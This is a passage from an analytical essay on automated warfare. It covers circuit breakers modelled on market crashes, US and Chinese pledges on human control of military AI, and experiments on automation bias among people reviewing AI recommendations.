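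Real batteries would run out of missiles long before the tenth reply, and missiles take time to fly. Computer attacks have fewer physical limits, so in *Army of None* (2018) Scharre is more concerned about software that automatically attacks the source of an intrusion. Such counterattacks could follow each other within milliseconds and hit third parties whose computers the first attacker had taken over. No such case was publicly known when Scharre wrote the book.

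In war, as at Knight, losses can also grow faster than supervisors can respond. Defense One (2015) used the flash crash to argue for keeping a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker". Its example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on. Petrov had minutes to think, whereas in the 2010 crash exchange software stopped the fall with a pause too short for discussion. Knight had people in the loop for 45 minutes, and they made the problem worse. The market cases are better evidence for automatic halts designed in advance than for human supervision during the event.

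But markets can use such brakes because they have a common authority that traders must obey. The Chicago exchange saw every order in its futures market and could stop all of them at once, though its pause did not apply to shares. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* criticized regulators for still not jointly examining the links between the markets. Exchanges can at least coordinate their rules. After the halts of March 2020, the futures exchange changed its overnight price limit from 5 to 7 percent to match the limit for shares. Countries at war have no common authority to adjust their rules for them.

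Exchanges can also reverse some of the damage, as they did when they canceled the most extreme trades of May 2010, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. Prices in that crash recovered within the hour. Knight's losses were permanent, but they were financial. Low share prices also attract buyers looking for a profit, and their purchases help end a crash, whereas deaths in a military clash create pressure to hit back.

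### Doing without a referee

*Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by Lieutenant Colonel Kyle Brown and two co-authors, proposes a circuit breaker for war. It would rely on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. A treaty would require every military AI system to pause or reduce attacks when the metric rose too fast, while sensors kept working so that commanders could see what was happening.

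They recognize that an aggressor might stay just below the threshold, and they suggest letting defenders respond in proportion. That exception would be hard to write, because both sides usually claim to be defending themselves. Measurement would also be harder than in a market, where every trader sees the same index, because each army would have its own count of the enemy's forces and good reason to distort it. A pause also favors whoever has just gained ground. Brown and his co-authors accept that defenders might suffer short-term defeats, but a government losing territory may not accept them.

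Hotlines need much less agreement. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that their leaders could communicate quickly. The 13 minutes of the futures crash might be long enough for a call, and the 45 minutes of Knight's malfunction certainly would be. But a leader has to know what to say. Knight's staff could not work out in that time what their own router was doing, and a president would have to explain a malfunction to an enemy who had just lost people to it.

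Governments can also agree on limits for particular situations. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. A captain can see where another ship's guns are pointing, but can't see the firing rule in its software, which its navy could change overnight. Brown and his co-authors cite the international ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for their treaty, but inspectors can count stocks of chemicals much more easily than they can verify which version of a program a battery will run in a crisis.

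A country can build limits into its own weapons without anyone else's consent. Stuxnet, a computer worm that specialists think the United States, Israel or both made to sabotage Iranian centrifuges, had several. It did nothing on computers without the right industrial controllers, each copy could spread by USB drive to only three other machines, and all copies were due to erase themselves on June 24, 2012. It still infected more than 100,000 computers. The limit of three applied to each copy, not to the total, so a worm that starts on one machine and uses its full allowance passes 100,000 infections in the eleventh round of copying. The check for the right controllers did more to contain the damage.

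The missile battery could have a limit on its total fire, like the capital limit that Knight failed to connect. After four automatic shots, for example, an officer would have to approve each further one. Like the Korean measure, this would suspend only the program, so the battery could still defend itself. It would also keep the battery from repeating an error at machine speed. But an enemy who learned the limit could send four cheap drones first and then the real attack, when the crew would again have to wait for approval. A limit of 40 would make this tactic more expensive, but it would also allow ten times as many mistaken shots before an officer had to step in.

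## Proposals to keep people in charge of the upper levels

A government that automates fighting has to settle which decisions people will still make. Some proposals divide decisions by level of war, leaving the fighting to software and the choice of aims to people. Others reserve certain kinds of action for people, or are meant to keep people in control of every step from finding a target to attacking it.

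### Which decisions people would keep

Allen and Husain would leave people the fewest decisions. People would only choose whether to fight and write broad instructions for machines to carry out. For the missile battery, the instruction might be to open a safe route for aircraft to the coast within a week. Software would choose the radars, the order of attack and the launchers. It would also have to decide anything the instruction left out, such as whether to hit a radar just across a neutral country's border. That strike could bring another country into the war, so the scheme works only if the people who write the instruction foresee such cases.

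US policy does not divide authority by level. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons, but the 2023 version exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, when crews have the least time to decide.

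In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill that would write the phrase into law and define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration wants to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

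In the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Trump was pushing for this too, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The committee would bar AI completely from one decision, the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Allison McManus was still urging Congress in late October to put strong limits into the bill. Until Congress adds them, the undefined phrase in the directive remains the main rule.

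Several academics want people to control the whole targeting process, not just the final shot. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) considers both limits on a system's design and oversight throughout its working life. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) focuses on decision support systems, where a person already formally makes the decision. It takes the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 used it to distinguish real control from a formality. A person has such control over a decision support system only if they can check its reading of the data, think about its recommendation, estimate the attack's effects and reject the advice. By this standard, the human approval at Minab would count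 as meaningful control only if the reviewers had a realistic chance of discovering that the building was a school.

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who described the agreement first broadly and then more narrowly. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover every level. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The narrower version comes close to a division by level, since it would require a person to launch a campaign but could let software carry out the fighting.

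China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), the agreement that Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The word "involved" also sets a very low standard, since it applies even to an Israeli analyst who spent 20 seconds on a target from Lavender.

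### Why the levels look like a natural boundary

The delay from human review matters least at the strategic level. Ten minutes of discussion would lose a ship that has one minute to stop a missile, but would lengthen a ten-day decision on whether to go to war by less than 0.1 percent.

Software also has more to learn from at the tactical level. Engineers can test missile-defense software against thousands of simulated missiles and see within seconds whether it stopped them. Governments rarely go to war, each time against a different enemy or for different reasons, and historians may still disagree decades later about whether the decision was a good one.

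Johnson opposes relying on this boundary, but some of his points support it. He accepts that automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgments are fairly predictable. He also lists questions that a program built for narrow tasks cannot settle, such as which interests justify soldiers' deaths and when a state should seek peace instead of escalating. A very capable language model can now give a thoughtful answer to either question. But the answer depends on what a country values, and its citizens can hold a government, but not a program, responsible for the choice.

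### Johnson's argument, step by step

Johnson objects that people who keep the strategic decisions may still lose control of what those decisions are about.

1. Crews who have to act quickly pass more of the work to software. Johnson cites research in which people deferred to machines more as tasks became harder, faster and more stressful.
2. The software then determines what the crew sees. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Johnson quotes, says that such a system has power over people's "cognitive intake", since it need not disclose what it left out.
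3. At some point the software meets a situation that its data did not cover, or the enemy feeds it false data, and it recommends the wrong action.
4. The crew follows the recommendation, and other systems that share the same data act on it before anybody has checked.
5. The enemy's government sees an attack and answers it. The attacker's own leaders have to respond with information that may have come through the same faulty system.

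Johnson mentions a 2003 case in which the earlier steps occurred. An American Patriot battery misidentified a friendly F/A-18, its operators failed to correct the error, and the pilot died. The later steps did not follow, because the aircraft was American. The same mistake against a neutral country's plane might have started a crisis.

He also uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's work to explain why moving authority up or down will not solve the problem. Surprises can start anywhere in a complex organization, so the people on the spot need freedom to deal with them. In a tightly coupled organization, errors spread quickly, so somebody at the center has to be able to stop everything at once. An automated force would be both complex and tightly coupled. If the missile battery's crew can override the network, they may catch an error that headquarters can't see, but they may also upset another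 unit's plan. If only headquarters can override it, the correction may arrive too late.

Johnson wrote in 2022 about systems built for single tasks, and better software would make wrong recommendations rarer. The last step in his argument would stay the same, because a government under attack can rarely tell whether the other side intended the attack. He gives good reasons to doubt that a line between the levels will contain a mistake. His remedy is more human involvement throughout the chain of command, but he gives weaker reasons to think that more people at the lower level would prevent mistakes. People decided to fire on both Iran Air 655 and Flight 752, and the consequences still spread far beyond the battle.

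### The chocolate factory

Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, share Johnson's worry about hurried people but draw almost the opposite conclusion. Their essay "Lucy in the Chocolate Factory" takes its title from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they can't keep up, so they hide unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and calls for the belt to run faster.

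The essay appeared in September 2024. *Beyond Intuition*, a podcast page from the college's online journal, War Room, gives that date for the whole series, although at least one copy of the essay is now dated September 2026. Hill and Gerras therefore made their prediction before the Iran war.

They predict that officers who have to approve machine recommendations in a fast war will improvise, for example by bundling decisions. Suppose software proposes 30 radars as targets and an officer approves them all with one click. If each identification has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. The officer has probably approved at least one mistake, even though a human formally authorized every strike.

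Officers may also accept recommendations without checking them properly, or change the system's settings without permission. They could lower the priority of certain decisions, ask for summaries instead of full files, or let the software handle more cases by itself. Each change would shorten the officer's queue, but Hill and Gerras warn that it could also disrupt units elsewhere that rely on the original settings, and that the damage may stay hidden for some time.

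The main real-world case is Lavender. One Israeli officer said that the targets never ended and that another 36,000 were waiting. A backlog that long gives everyone a reason to prefer shorter checks. Checking each target for 20 seconds would take 200 hours, or ten hours for each of 20 analysts. Checking each for ten minutes would take 6,000 hours, or more than seven 40-hour weeks for the same team.

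In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that a human was always responsible for the use of force. Hill and Gerras think that this responsibility will become an illusion at machine speed, and that armed forces will probably end up letting machines make lethal decisions alone. They add that a machine designed to limit harm to people might choose more humanely than an officer relying on one designed only to give advice. War Room (2024) used the line "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose" to promote a later podcast with them.

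Their untested prediction rests on psychology, a few accounts from Gaza and an analogy to a chocolate factory. It also assumes that the officers cannot slow the pace of their work. That is true of a crew under missile attack, but military superiors often set the pace, as the supervisor did in the factory.

### Pressure from the enemy and pressure from headquarters

Amoroso and colleagues base their chapter on the difference between an "inherent" shortage of time, which the situation itself imposes, and an "induced" one, which arises when superiors press people to keep up with the software.

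Their example of inherent pressure is a warning of nuclear attack. A missile typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch, and some planners want AI to detect launches sooner so that leaders have longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that this would work, because somebody has to verify the warning. If the software detects a launch three minutes sooner but officers need an extra five minutes to confirm it, the president has two minutes less to think than before.

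Very accurate software would still need such checks. A program that examined its sensor data once a minute and raised a false alarm only once in a million examinations would produce a false alarm about every two years. Real attacks are far rarer, so any single alarm would probably be false. The check would also take longer if the program made mistakes that a human observer never would, or gave no understandable reason for its warning.

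Amoroso and colleagues use Gaza as an example of induced pressure, citing reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call that quote anonymous Israeli sources. According to one source, software raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. Reviewers said that the work was like a factory and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. If the sources are right, the enemy did not impose the 20-second check, because commanders could have hired more reviewers, set a longer minimum time for each target or let the list grow.

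Hill and Gerras could answer that armies don't really have a free choice, because one that checks slowly will lose to one that doesn't. This argument is persuasive when a missile battery faces an attacking aircraft, but much less so when the target is a fixed building that has been on a target list for years.

The distinction also shows a weakness in dividing authority by level, because people cannot tell from a decision's level how much time they have to make it.

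| | Minutes or less | A day or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | A missile is approaching a ship | Planners want to strike a fixed building |
| Strategic | Sensors report a nuclear attack | A government considers starting a war |

A rule that gave software every tactical decision would automate the strike on the building, even though people have time to check it. It would not help a president who has minutes to respond to the nuclear warning. Dividing decisions by how much time there actually is, and by how much harm a mistake would do, fits these cases better. But this division would be harder to write into a rule, because commanders would be tempted to call every decision urgent.

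### AI in decisions to go to war

AI may come to be used even in the decision to start a war, the clearest example of a strategic decision. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, call its more direct use in such decisions "imminent and inevitable" and describe two ways it could happen.

The first is automated self-defense. Two countries' underwater drones might react to each other until one attacks, or software might answer a cyberattack with its own. In such a case, the government has in effect let a machine decide whether to start a war, though its leaders may believe they have automated only a tactical response and kept the strategic choice.

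The second is advice to leaders deciding whether to fight. They need to know how serious a threat is, what the enemy will do next and what would follow from each option, and software can offer predictions on all three. AI already contributes indirectly through the intelligence that leaders read. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested programs that predict enemy attacks.

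A president who receives such a forecast still makes the final decision, as Bessent's version of the agreement with China would require. But if the program puts the chance of an enemy attack within a week at 80 percent, advisers who want to wait have to explain why they disagree with the forecast. They may not be able to, because wars are too rare for anyone to check whether attacks forecast at 80 percent happen eight times in ten.

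Erskine and Miller worry less about machines escaping control than about leaders giving up responsibility. A leader may defer to language models because they write as though they had weighed the evidence and the ethics. Erskine and Miller describe the models as merely predicting the next symbol, which understates what current ones can do. But the concern applies to more capable models too, because a better adviser is easier to defer to and the leader will still have to answer for the war.

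The evidence for "inevitable" is weaker. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI arranged to supply their models for defense or national security work. These arrangements show that tools are available and that firms want governments to use them for important decisions, but not how much weight a president or prime minister would give to the advice. Leaders have often ignored their own intelligence services. Still, a proposal to keep people in charge at the top has to cover the advice leaders receive as well as who signs the order.

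### What experiments have found about automation bias

Johnson predicts that hurried people will defer to machines, as do Hill and Gerras. Experiments support the idea that people follow bad advice from software, but the evidence that hurry makes this more likely is weaker. Most of it comes from outside the armed forces.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice and time pressure together in *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images. AI advice improved the estimates overall, but it also led to a 7 percent rate of automation bias, meaning that experts abandoned a correct first estimate because the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The group was small and the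 pathologists were not in physical danger, so the results might differ in combat.

Wrong advice had a larger effect on doctors in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases. Half could consult correct advice from a language model, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85 percent and the second about 73 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Part of that gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Even so, the trained doctors did not catch all the errors.

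Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to war, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or from AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

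The highest error rates come from an older study, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. When the automatic aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid missed it 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. A reviewer who approved wrong targets at the same rate would stop only about 35 of every 100. Trained officers might do better than students, though they would also have more to lose by being slow.

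Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran experiments with 2,854 people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants. The participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. If that holds for armies, replacing the software with a human analyst would not by itself make the reviewer more careful.

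Amoroso and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may trust either kind of adviser because people tend to judge from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. A target file shows the coordinates and the reasons for attacking, but not the school's website if nobody looked for it. Reviewers may also accept the software's advice to protect their careers, since an officer who wrongly overrides the software gets the blame, while one who accepts its advice can blame the software.

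### Remedies, and which ones researchers have tested

Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow down high-stakes decisions and to warn users who seem to be relying too much on the software. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) offers some experimental support. In its experiment, 199 people did a nutrition task with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Participants who had to either make a decision before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it accepted wrong advice less often than those who were just shown it with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. If an armed force lets officers choose their own interfaces, they may therefore pick less safe ones.

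Personal responsibility can also help. In a follow-up study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their accuracy or their overall performance. These participants made fewer automation errors. The Israeli reviewers reportedly had the opposite incentive, because their superiors counted approved targets. Counting the mistakes that reviewers catch instead would take little effort. A headquarters could test reviewers by adding a few known errors to the target list each day, if it could reliably remove them before anyone fired.

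Training has weaker support. Amoroso and colleagues want courses that teach officers to doubt the system as well as operate it, but they did not test their proposed remedies on military staffs. The results from Pakistan make such courses seem sensible, though that trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped.

Limits on area and duration, by contrast, do not depend on anyone's alertness. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended such limits for autonomous weapons in 2021. If the missile battery may fire automatically for 20 minutes, only into one valley and no more than once every five minutes, it can make at most four or five mistakes before a person has to act. Engineers can test on a range whether the battery obeys these limits, much as an exchange can test its trading halts, but they cannot test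 whether the enemy will wait to attack until the 20 minutes are over. Even a few shots can do serious harm. The *Vincennes* fired only two missiles at Flight 655, and a limit of four would have allowed both.

Slower default settings would apply the same idea to time. Software could hold every planned strike for, say, 15 minutes unless an officer recorded a reason to go faster. The delay would make almost no difference for a building that planners nominated two days earlier, but an officer would have to use the exception to strike a launcher that will reach a tunnel in ten minutes. If officers used the exception for most targets, their superiors would at least have a record of how often they did so and why. The nutrition experiment suggests that a forced pause can make people think, but its participants could not switch the pause off.

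The remaining proposal would return authority to higher levels when conditions change. The general who wrote the missile battery's firing rules assumed, for example, that no neutral aircraft would fly nearby. If a neutral air force arrives, the battery should lose permission to fire automatically until the general has reviewed the rules. Turkey's government faced this kind of change when Russia began flying over Syria in 2015, but it kept its existing rule. Returning the decision to leaders gives them a chance to reconsider, but they may make the same choice.

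Somebody also has to notice that conditions have changed. A crew in the middle of a fight may miss it, and software can detect only the changes its designers thought of. An expiry date avoids this problem because if permission lapses every 24 hours unless the general renews it, the slower level has to look at the rules once a day even if nobody has raised an alarm. But if the enemy jams the link just before the deadline, the battery must either stop firing automatically, which the enemy can exploit, or carry on under rules that nobody has reviewed.

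The closest thing to a trial came in the Air Force's DASH round of July 2026, when the rules changed mid-exercise, but the Air Force's account does not give the number of crews that noticed in time.
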